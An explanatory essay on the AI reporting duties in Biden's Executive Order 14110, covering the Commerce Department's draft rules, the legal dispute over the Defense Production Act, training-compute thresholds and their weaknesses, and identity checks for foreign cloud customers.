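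Commerce had long used this power to survey particular industries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, conducts these surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the armed forces, NASA and others. The bureau asks companies about their staff, suppliers, finances, production, research and foreign competition, partly to learn which manufacturing skills the country is losing. Companies have to answer, but answering takes only staff time, whereas a priority order can make a manufacturer delay its regular customers' orders.

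### The first demands

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. That day Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over the safety results. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* reproduces the Wired article that quoted her. The White House used the word "compel" for the survey in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

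A year after the order, the Department of Commerce reported that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. Outsiders cannot check how complete or alarming the companies' answers were, because the Act protects them as confidential. Publishing a detailed account of how a model helps with bioweapons would be unwise, and companies are likely to be franker in private. But confidentiality also means that the signatories of the 2023 warnings, who wanted the public to take the danger seriously, would not have learned anything from the reports.

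Biden had ordered companies to report "on an ongoing basis", and Commerce later called the January survey a pilot. The department needed a regulation to replace the one-time survey with permanent, regular reporting.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department announced its draft rule on 9 September 2024, published it in the Federal Register (2024) two days later and gave the public until 11 October to comment. Under the draft, a company would have had to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter about any large training run or computing cluster that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent the company questions.

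| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Notify the bureau of large training runs and clusters | By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
| Resubmit an incomplete notification or answer | Within 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | Within 7 days, unless the bureau grants more time |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after a notification |

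This is fast for a government questionnaire but slow for AI development, because a company that changed its plans at short notice could have trained a model before the government knew anything useful about it. Suppose a company decided in late April to train a very large model, and the training ran from 1 May to 9 August. It would have had to notify the bureau by 15 July and answer the first questions by the middle of August, after the training had ended. But companies usually plan runs of this size months ahead, so the April notification would often have included them.

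The bureau's questions had to address the training, weights and test results listed in the executive order, but the bureau could also ask for "other information" on safety, reliability or anything else that raised national security concerns. Commerce presented the "other information" category as one of the order's requirements, but Section 4.2(a) does not contain it. The addition was useful for safety because it let the bureau ask about dangers that nobody had thought of in 2023. It also made the duty open-ended, which is awkward under a law that requires officials to define the scope of an inquiry first.

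The draft applied to citizens, permanent residents, American organizations, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. Commerce defined "company" to include universities and research centers, but estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-funded technology firms. Reporting would have taken 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies had shared the work equally, each would have spent about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time, which is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model.

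The penalties were also small. The draft rule set none of its own, so the maximum for willfully failing to report was the Act's $10,000 fine or year in prison. A leading laboratory would hardly notice the fine, but the prison term might have worried the executives who signed the forms. The president could also have asked a federal court to order a company to file its report, but the court could not have stopped the training on this ground, because the rule did not require permission to train a model.

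Commerce appears never to have made the rule final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as a proposal in mid-November, after Trump had won the election on a promise to repeal Biden's order. Trump repealed it in January 2025. The permanent reporting system that Biden ordered in October 2023 therefore never fully took effect, and reporting went no further than the mandatory survey and the notifications that companies sent Commerce during 2024.

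### The official reason for asking

Biden needed a reason connected to national defense to use the Act, and the danger of AI was not enough by itself. Section 4.2(a) therefore begins by stating that the reporting duty is meant to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

Commerce explained this reasoning in detail in the 2024 draft. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable, and makers of satellites and radar use them to filter out noise. More general models could improve these products further, so the defense industry needs to adopt them to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore has to know how many American companies are building such models, partly to decide whether it should "stimulate development". The pause letter's signatories wanted nearly the opposite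 from government oversight.

Commerce also gave three reasons that had more to do with safety:

- Weapons and other defense products that contain unreliable models could cause accidents, so officials need to know how companies test them.
- Hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model, so officials need to know how well companies protect it.
- Foreign adversaries or non-state actors could use models to develop weapons, so officials need to know which dangerous abilities developers have found.

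The last of these reasons is closest to the 2023 warnings. To justify it, Commerce listed the same four testing subjects as the executive order, including self-replication. But it discussed only what people might do with a model, and did not explain why a model that copies itself would threaten national defense. Officials would have collected evidence about loss of control of AI while giving misuse as the reason.

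The Act's wording may also explain how the executive order described the danger. Mehra quotes the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, including "national economic security and national public health or safety". Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to serious risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The drafters probably borrowed an established legal formula, which doesn't mention humanity because it comes from a defense statute. Even a White House lawyer who fully accepted the extinction statement would have had good reason to write about national security here.

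### The case that Biden exceeded the Act

Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Raimondo in early February 2024. According to a release by the Utah Attorney General, they argued that the Act allows a president to order the production of materials for military defense, but not to supervise the development of a new technology. They also objected that the order created a "gatekeeping function" for Commerce, as Shaw reported, and called the reporting duty a pretext for finding out who was developing AI and pressing them to build models to the administration's liking.

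The complaint about gatekeeping is wrong because companies did not need anyone's permission to proceed. The fear of pressure is more reasonable. Officials who know about a company's unreleased products have some leverage over it, and the attorneys general reasonably objected that the government had not explained how it would use the information. But Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to report on the political content of their models' answers, which was what the attorneys general feared most.

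In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the objection with Raimondo at a budget hearing. He said that Congress had meant the Act for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that AI was "not tanks and missiles", but that in the modern world AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones were "all technology". Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) reports the exchange. The foundation, which opposed the rule, added that the Act exists to remedy shortages and that there was no shortage of AI.

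Obernolte was wrong to tie the Act to wartime, since Congress wrote it to meet defense needs in peacetime too and later extended it to energy and disasters. Raimondo's answer was little better, because technology is not automatically a matter of national defense. Her argument would have let Commerce survey video game makers. Her department made a much more careful case three months later in the draft rule.

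The fullest legal criticism is a brief by Ashley Mehra, a law student at Yale, for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that the information power is broad, but argues that it exists only to help the president administer the rest of the Act, which is meant to keep critical goods and services available for defense. In her view, Biden wanted information to deal with fraud, bias, lost jobs and speculative future harms. She also argues that AI was not in short supply, and that the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than a way to protect any particular supply.

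Mehra thinks a court might have agreed. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to let Harry Truman take over steel mills during the Korean War, showing that judges will not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. She also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress did so clearly. The Supreme Court used this doctrine against an environmental regulation in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

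Her history raises the question of how far the information power reaches. During the Korean War, the Office of Price Stabilization, which administered price controls, collected information from businesses under this same section, so the power once served broad regulation of the civilian economy. But the Act itself authorized price controls, which means the office was collecting information to carry out a power it already had. Congress has never added a power to regulate software safety to the Act.

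### The case that he stayed within it

Mehra wrongly takes most of the order's supposed aims from its opening statement of purpose and general principles, where the passages she quotes on fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI content appear. Section 4.2(a), which contains the reporting duty, has its own stated purpose, which concerns reliable AI for national defense and critical infrastructure. A judge would probably have given more weight to that purpose than to the introduction, which covers the whole order, including its provisions on visas and health care.

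The 2003 amendment also weakens the argument about shortages. Congress expressly allowed the government to study "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense", and it is normal to study an industry before anything runs short. By 2024 the defense industry was already using AI, so a survey of who makes the most capable models, how reliable the models are and whether a foreign government could steal them seems to fall well within that authority.

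The major questions doctrine would also have been hard to apply. Commerce expected the whole industry to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million, far less than the costs at stake in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which was about how the country generates its electricity. Mehra suggests that the true cost might be larger because compliance could delay products. But the draft did not require companies to delay anything, so she would need to show why filing a report would delay a release.

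Mehra herself thinks a narrower reporting requirement would be lawful. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court, ruling on a Bill Clinton order about government purchasing, required a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the law behind it. In her view, a president could make AI companies disclose security weaknesses if he tied the demand to identifiable foreign threats and concrete defense needs. Much of what Commerce asked for, such as how companies protect their weights from sophisticated attackers, already comes close to meeting that standard. The disagreement is therefore mainly over the reasons a president gives and over particular questions, such as those on self-replication, that have a weaker link to defense production.

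Her best remaining point is about duration. An industry study normally covers a set subject and then ends, but Commerce proposed to question companies every quarter for as long as they kept building large models, and its questions included a catch-all category. A court might well have accepted the January survey but rejected the permanent version.

Industry's response was less hostile than the state officials' letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned against excessive burdens and asked the Commerce Department to clarify which information companies had to report repeatedly, store the answers securely and exempt them from public-records requests, suggesting that it expected the rule to take effect. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) did ask the department to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of the Act. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the public comments that a court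 challenge was unlikely and that reporting was "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped it. The next administration did abandon the policy, so the legal question appears never to have reached a judge.

### Was the duty extraordinary?

The reporting duty looks extraordinary because it rested on a national defense law. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) stressed that a 73-year-old national security law now governed a booming commercial industry. The companies it covered mostly sold chatbots and software to the public. Congress had not voted on AI reporting, and this part of the order was not based on a war or declared emergency.

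However, the government also used this power outside emergencies. Commerce had been sending mandatory surveys to ordinary industries for years, and it planned to collect the AI reports through the same program, under an existing paperwork approval. Roll Call wrote that presidents "routinely" use their authority under the Act. Estevez, who led Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, similarly defended the rule in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), saying it would build on the bureau's "long history" of surveys of the defense industry.

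On the question of burden, the comparison with other dangerous industries supports his side. American drug companies must notify the Food and Drug Administration and normally wait 30 days before they first test a new medicine on people, and they must obtain its approval before they sell it. An aircraft manufacturer needs a government certificate for each new design. An AI company under Section 4.2(a) had to do much less, because it could go ahead whatever its report contained. If Congress had passed the same duty as a law, hardly anyone would have called it an emergency measure.

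But Congress wrote the drug and aviation laws specifically for those industries, after long public argument about how much control the government should have. With AI, the president applied a general power over defense suppliers to an industry that Congress had not chosen to regulate. The supervision was ordinary, and less strict than many industries face. Biden's way of establishing it was more unusual, though he used one of the more routine powers in an exceptional law.

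He could have gone further under Title I of the same Act, which allows a president to allocate materials and facilities for national defense. In principle, a president convinced that a training run endangered the country might have tried to use this power to deny the developer the necessary chips. The legal objections would have been far stronger than those to a survey, and a court might have stopped him quickly. But this would have been the kind of emergency action the pause letter's signatories had in mind when they asked governments to impose a moratorium.

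Raimondo seems to have viewed the survey as a substitute for powers she lacked. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, she suggested at the same June 2024 hearing that Commerce was relying on the Act because Congress had not given it a newer authority, and she asked for more tools for the bureau.

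## The computing-power thresholds

Most AI developers never owed the Commerce Department a report, because the duty in Section 4.2(a) applied only above certain amounts of computing power. Biden set these amounts in Section 4.2(b) as interim thresholds, which would apply until Commerce defined its own. According to the text in the Federal Register, they covered:

- Any model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
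- Any model whose developers trained it primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, using more than 10^23 operations.
- Any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single datacenter and had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second.

The model thresholds count every operation in a training run, while the cluster threshold measures speed in operations per second. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, confused the two and reported the main threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the cluster threshold.

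The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the main one, presumably because a specialized model could help someone design a pathogen without being large. Developers could already reach it in 2023. OpenAI had used about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, three times the threshold, to train its GPT-3 language model in 2020, according to Morrison Foerster.

Biden told Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis", in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. He did not specify whether the thresholds should go up or down, so Commerce could have raised them as training runs grew or lowered them as smaller models became more dangerous. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called 10^26 an "arbitrary threshold", which is a fair description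 but a weak criticism, because the number was a placeholder. Paul Scharre of CNAS said experts did not yet know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify, according to TIME's *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023).

In its draft rule of September 2024, Commerce kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, left biological models to a separate survey, raised the networking-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single datacenter. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise, a company could have halved its total by counting the pair as one.

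### Did the model also have to be dual-use?

Section 4.2(a) applies to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", which the order defines partly by their dangerous abilities. The main threshold in Section 4.2(b) covers "any model" above 10^26 operations and does not mention that definition. An enormous video generator trained by a film studio could have exceeded the threshold even if it could not help anyone build a weapon, but the order required companies to report training plans, weights and test results only for dual-use foundation models.

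Morrison Foerster noticed this mismatch and suggested that any model above the thresholds met the definition. This is plausible for general-purpose models, which would probably be very capable at that size, but much less plausible for biological models. A model trained mainly on protein sequences could fail the definition's conditions on broad data, general use and size. If such a model also had to meet the definition, the biological threshold would have covered almost nothing.

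The better reading is that computing power alone triggered the duty until Commerce set other conditions. The word "potential" supports this because it includes untested models. Commerce did not settle the matter in 2024. It wrote in the preamble to its draft that the requirements were intended for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions, but the proposed regulation covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26. The film studio would therefore have had to notify the department.

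### From chips to thresholds

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Together they can perform 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second, so the company has to report the cluster. At that speed, training a model with 10^26 operations, the main threshold, would take at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

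Real training takes longer because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and engineers have to deal with breakdowns. If the chips achieve 35% of their theoretical speed, the same run takes about 33 days.

| Training run | At full theoretical speed | At 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations (biological threshold) | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) | 2.4 days | 7 days |
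| 10^26 (main threshold) | 11.6 days | 33 days |
| 4.6 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok-3) | 53 days | 152 days |

A company with half as many chips would not have to report its cluster, but it could still pass the main threshold in about 66 days at 35% utilization and would then have to report the model. With older chips the threshold was much harder to reach. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an earlier chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26.

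Whether a cluster met the threshold also depended on how the company measured its chips' speed. Morrison Foerster estimated that the threshold meant about 50,000 H100 chips, using Nvidia's advertised speed of nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second. That speed assumes sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros. Commerce specified in its draft that companies should measure capacity "without sparsity", which roughly doubles the number of H100s needed to about 100,000. Until then, two companies with identical clusters could have disagreed about whether they had to report.

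### Which models were above the line?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates the training compute of leading models, a figure few companies publish. When a developer has disclosed enough about its chips, training time or data, Epoch calculates the total from those details. Otherwise, it often infers the total from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this second method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

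| Model | Announced | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High |
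| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |

GPT-4, the most capable public model when Biden signed the order, was trained with an estimated one-fifth of the threshold computing power. The true figure would have to be nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4 to have crossed the threshold.

No company appears to have released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released the following month, as the first such model in its data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that no known model had exceeded that threshold at the time of writing.

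But the duty to report began with plans for training, and xAI almost certainly passed 10^26 operations on Grok-3 while the order was in force. It released the model four weeks after the order was revoked on 20 January. If the run had passed the threshold only after that date, xAI would have had to perform the other 3.6 × 10^26 operations in those four weeks. This would have taken about 425,000 of the chips in the example above at 35% utilization, and xAI had between 100,000 and 200,000. The company therefore should have told Commerce about Grok-3. Commerce keeps the answers confidential, so the public does not know whether it did.

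OpenAI may have had a reportable model too. tymchow's newsletter article *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts the pre-training compute of GPT-4.5 at ten times that of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^26 operations. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Epoch AI's estimate is a third of that figure, but Epoch has low confidence in it, and GPT-4.5 would be above the threshold if the true amount were 2.2 times the estimate.

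OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 also shows a weakness in the cluster threshold. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the OpenAI engineer Amin Tootoonchian as saying that the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to use several. A developer that spread its chips across several datacenters could have kept each site below 10^20. It would still have had to report a model above 10^26, but officials tracking large pools of computing power would have missed the hardware. This was a good reason for Commerce to drop the single-datacenter condition.

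### The European Union's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of Biden's. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model above this level is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. Training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations as the European threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 by mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out.

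The European duties are also heavier. According to Heim and Koessler, developers have to notify the European Commission, test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models and equipment against attack. Biden required only reports. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the European law does not cover fewer models, even though it is stricter.

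The tenfold difference is smaller than it looks, because training compute rises tenfold in about 20 months at the growth rate that Heim and Koessler give, four times a year. But it meant that the European law covered the most powerful models people were already using, while the White House's threshold would apply only to future models.

The EU also counts operations more broadly. Its Act includes computing power used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model) and to fine-tune a model (train it further for particular tasks or behavior). A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of synthetic data generation and fine-tuning would total 1.1 × 10^26. That model might or might not have crossed the executive order's threshold of 10^26, because Biden did not define which stages of training counted. Commerce included fine-tuning in its 2024 draft.

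### Why count operations?

Officials looking for dangerous models have to decide which models to ask about before anyone has tested them. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for this purpose. They start with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors as developers use more compute to train them. A model that makes fewer errors tends to have more abilities, some of which may be dangerous. More people are also likely to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

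The practical advantages are at least as important:

- A developer can estimate the total before training starts, whereas tests of a model's abilities have to wait until there is a model.
- The calculation is cheap and needs no agreement on what counts as dangerous.
- Cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the model.
- A developer that uses less compute to avoid the duty will generally get a weaker model.
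- Small developers cannot afford runs of this size, so they escape the paperwork.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) expected that the most advanced models would soon need hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power, so a rule based on compute would affect only a handful of rich companies.

Heim and Koessler think officials should use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine, but not which safeguards to require. They think the executive order mostly follows this approach, and they are right, because a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model only had to report to the government.

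Such a rule does relatively little harm when it mistakenly covers a harmless model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument about registration duties: some companies may have to do "more paperwork than regulators may have intended". The paper accepts that rules restricting which models companies may release would need a much more careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks. But the argument leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a threshold misses a dangerous model. The government may then learn of the danger only after people start using the model, which could be much worse than extra paperwork if the danger is a weapons-related ability.

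### Why the number can mislead

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Anderljung and Korinek, who support compute thresholds, concede part of her argument, writing that compute is a proxy for a model's capability and capability is a proxy for its risk.

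As researchers find better ways to train models, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a threshold that indicated danger in 2023 may be far too high a few years later. Heim and Koessler respond that this happens gradually and is different from a developer deliberately avoiding the rule. They also think Hooker misrepresents what existing rules use thresholds for. Their response is a good answer to her charge that thresholds fail if the government keeps updating them, but Commerce never finished its first update.

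Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The small model can come close to the larger one's abilities with far fewer operations, and the larger model's operations do not normally count toward the smaller one's total. A company could thus report its largest model while somebody else released a distilled copy that fell below the threshold.

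Improvements after pre-training raise the same problem. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that they can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, might then perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27. Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and later developers might fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring it each time would be impractical.

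Computing power used when people run a model is even harder to add to a training total, because the same model would be above the line for one user and below it for another. A system can use this power to reason at length before answering, or to produce many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model below the line as powerful as those above it. The gains have limits, since a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual computing power might waste most of it.

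The threshold might even encourage some of these methods. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told TIME that companies could aim for similar performance with less compute, particularly if reporting threatened their trade secrets. Morrison Foerster predicted models and clusters "right below the established thresholds", noting that after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Nvidia designed export chips just under the limit. Still, a company that held back its best model to avoid a few weeks of paperwork would probably have lost more to its competitors than it saved.

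### GPT-5 and the models that followed

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the critics' best evidence. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold from each whole-numbered GPT model to the next. At that pace, GPT-5 would have used around 2 × 10^27 operations, 20 times the threshold.

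The change came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Then researchers found techniques for training models to reason, which made additional post-training far more productive. Epoch AI gives an illustration in dollars:

| | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
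| Older approach | $200 million | $2 million |
| Reasoning techniques, similar performance | $20 million | $2 million |

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies from test to test. It applies only to the final training run. OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 overall, because it ran more experiments.

If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26, and the executive order's main threshold would have missed OpenAI's best model of 2025 even if Trump had left the order in place. If GPT-4.5 in fact used 2 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 could have been above or below the threshold. More broadly, according to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which would put them below about 6 × 10^25.

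Post-training compute has also grown too large to ignore. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers are increasing it tenfold every four months, a rate that could not continue for long. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute because they assumed the rest was tiny, which was a fair assumption in 2024 but a poor one a year later.

A fixed threshold covers more models each year. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many companies compete. It projected more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above the European threshold by the end of 2028. An agency designed to question a dozen companies would struggle with this many models, especially if it had to keep the companies'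 answers secure.

A threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing some of the most capable. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether updates should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while falling costs and reassuring test results are reasons to raise it. They suggest combining compute with other measures, such as tests of a model's abilities or its number of users. This would be more accurate, but neither measure is available before training, when the executive order's duty began.

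The case for compute thresholds may be recovering. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably return to larger training runs with its next flagship model. According to a July 2026 version of Epoch AI's research summary, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the largest known run is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed, which a reporting duty would have made less likely.

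Even a well-chosen threshold gives only temporary warning. Epoch AI found that abilities of the most advanced models appear less than a year later in models that can run on a personal computer. Reports on the largest models could still give officials some months to prepare for a dangerous ability before smaller models acquired it.

### What the number shows about intent

A senior White House official said at the time that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was "primarily forward-looking", according to CIO Dive. The White House had not considered restricting systems that were already public, such as by withdrawing them from sale. Scharre, who attended a briefing, told TIME that officials had set the threshold so that the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it. Eleven months later, Commerce wrote in its draft rule that the threshold still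 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

The chosen threshold therefore covered no existing product, much as the companies' July pledges had applied only to models more powerful than those already available. This was convenient for the White House, because no company had to report on a chatbot it was already selling and the Commerce Department had time to prepare. A threshold of 10^25 would have required OpenAI to report on GPT-4 within months.

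But the 10^26 threshold was too low to be purely symbolic. TIME reported that training compute was doubling every six months. GPT-4's training compute was a little more than two doublings below the threshold, so on that trend a developer would have crossed it by about spring 2024, within Biden's term. Officials who only wanted to appear to act could have chosen 10^27. The officials who set the threshold seem to have expected reports soon, but the industry's training compute grew more slowly than that trend, so the first known model above the threshold came after Biden had left office.

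By looking ahead to more powerful systems, the White House came closer to the 2023 warnings than it had in most of its statements about bias or fraud. But the pause letter's signatories wanted developers to stop before building anything more powerful than GPT-4, while Biden let developers use almost five times GPT-4's training compute before they had to tell the government anything.

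## Rules for cloud customers and DNA orders

Commerce's draft reporting rule covered American companies and anyone located in the United States. A company abroad could therefore have rented American computers over the internet and trained a model above the threshold without reporting it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed these customers in Sections 4.2(c) and (d). Section 4.4 addressed people who buy synthetic DNA, some of whom might use AI to help make a pathogen.

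### An emergency about hackers

Cloud companies rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The government calls this "infrastructure as a service". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the draft rule on cloud customers, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then quickly move to new ones. Some go through foreign resellers, who buy capacity from an American provider and may not record who their own customers are.

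In April 2015, Barack Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Donald Trump extended it to cloud services in Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, and told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Building on both orders, Biden found that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with the emergency, and he let Commerce use all the president's powers under the 1977 act to carry out Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of his own order.

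The identity checks predated the warnings of 2023. Commerce had asked for public comments on them in September 2021, eighteen months before the pause letter, and received 21. Biden added two requirements in 2023. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with possible uses in hacking, and foreign resellers would also have to verify their customers' identities.

### What cloud companies would have had to do

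Commerce published the draft rule on 29 January 2024. Each American provider or reseller would have had to:

- Collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it.
- Verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign owners, by methods the provider could largely choose.
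- Keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.
- Certify each year that its procedures were up to date, and state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.
- Hold foreign resellers to the same standard, and drop within 30 days any that did not meet it.

The AI report was much shorter. A provider would have told Commerce who the customer was and that the training run existed. Commerce did not ask for test results or security measures, as it did from American developers, so officials would have learned that a foreign laboratory was training a large model but not what the model could do. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider would have had to report any deal that "results or could result" in such training, if it knew this or was aware of a high probability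 of it. A provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not checking.

Until Commerce set its own conditions, Biden's order limited cloud reports to training that exceeded both the model and cluster thresholds, though exceeding either one was enough to make a domestic developer report. A foreign customer could have avoided a cloud report by using a cluster half the threshold size for twice as long.

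Commerce proposed a broader definition, covering models that could help with vulnerability discovery, disinformation, target selection or "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up access). It left the numerical thresholds to later notices. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. That is probably right, since any capable language model can write a convincing fraudulent email.

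Under Trump's 2021 order, the draft would also have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or for customers in a country that was a significant source of it. This power was stronger than anything in the duty on American developers. The Secretary would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and weigh the harm to American business. A large training run alone could not have justified cutting off a customer.

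Commerce proposed to enforce the rule with the penalties in the 1977 act. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, far more than American developers risked under the Defense Production Act.

### Objections to the cloud rule

Most of the objections Commerce discussed in the draft dated from the 2021 consultation, before anyone had proposed the AI reports. Companies said compliance would be expensive, foreign customers would move to foreign providers, and the identity checks had to follow European and Californian privacy law. Some commenters thought the scheme would fail because skilled hackers would get around the checks.

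The last objection is strong for ordinary hacking, because a criminal who needs one small server for an afternoon can use a stolen credit card and a false name. It is much weaker for AI training. A run above 10^26 operations costs many millions of dollars and occupies a large part of a data center for weeks, so the provider is likely to know something about the customer. The customer could still hide behind a shell company, which is why Commerce wanted to know about owners.

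The AI report had a different weakness. Hackers rarely need to train one of the world's largest models, since they can adapt a smaller published one for much less money. The foreign customers likely to cross the threshold were large companies and governments, so the report would have been more useful for tracking their progress than for catching criminals. Commerce still justified it as a measure against hackers because the emergency was about them.

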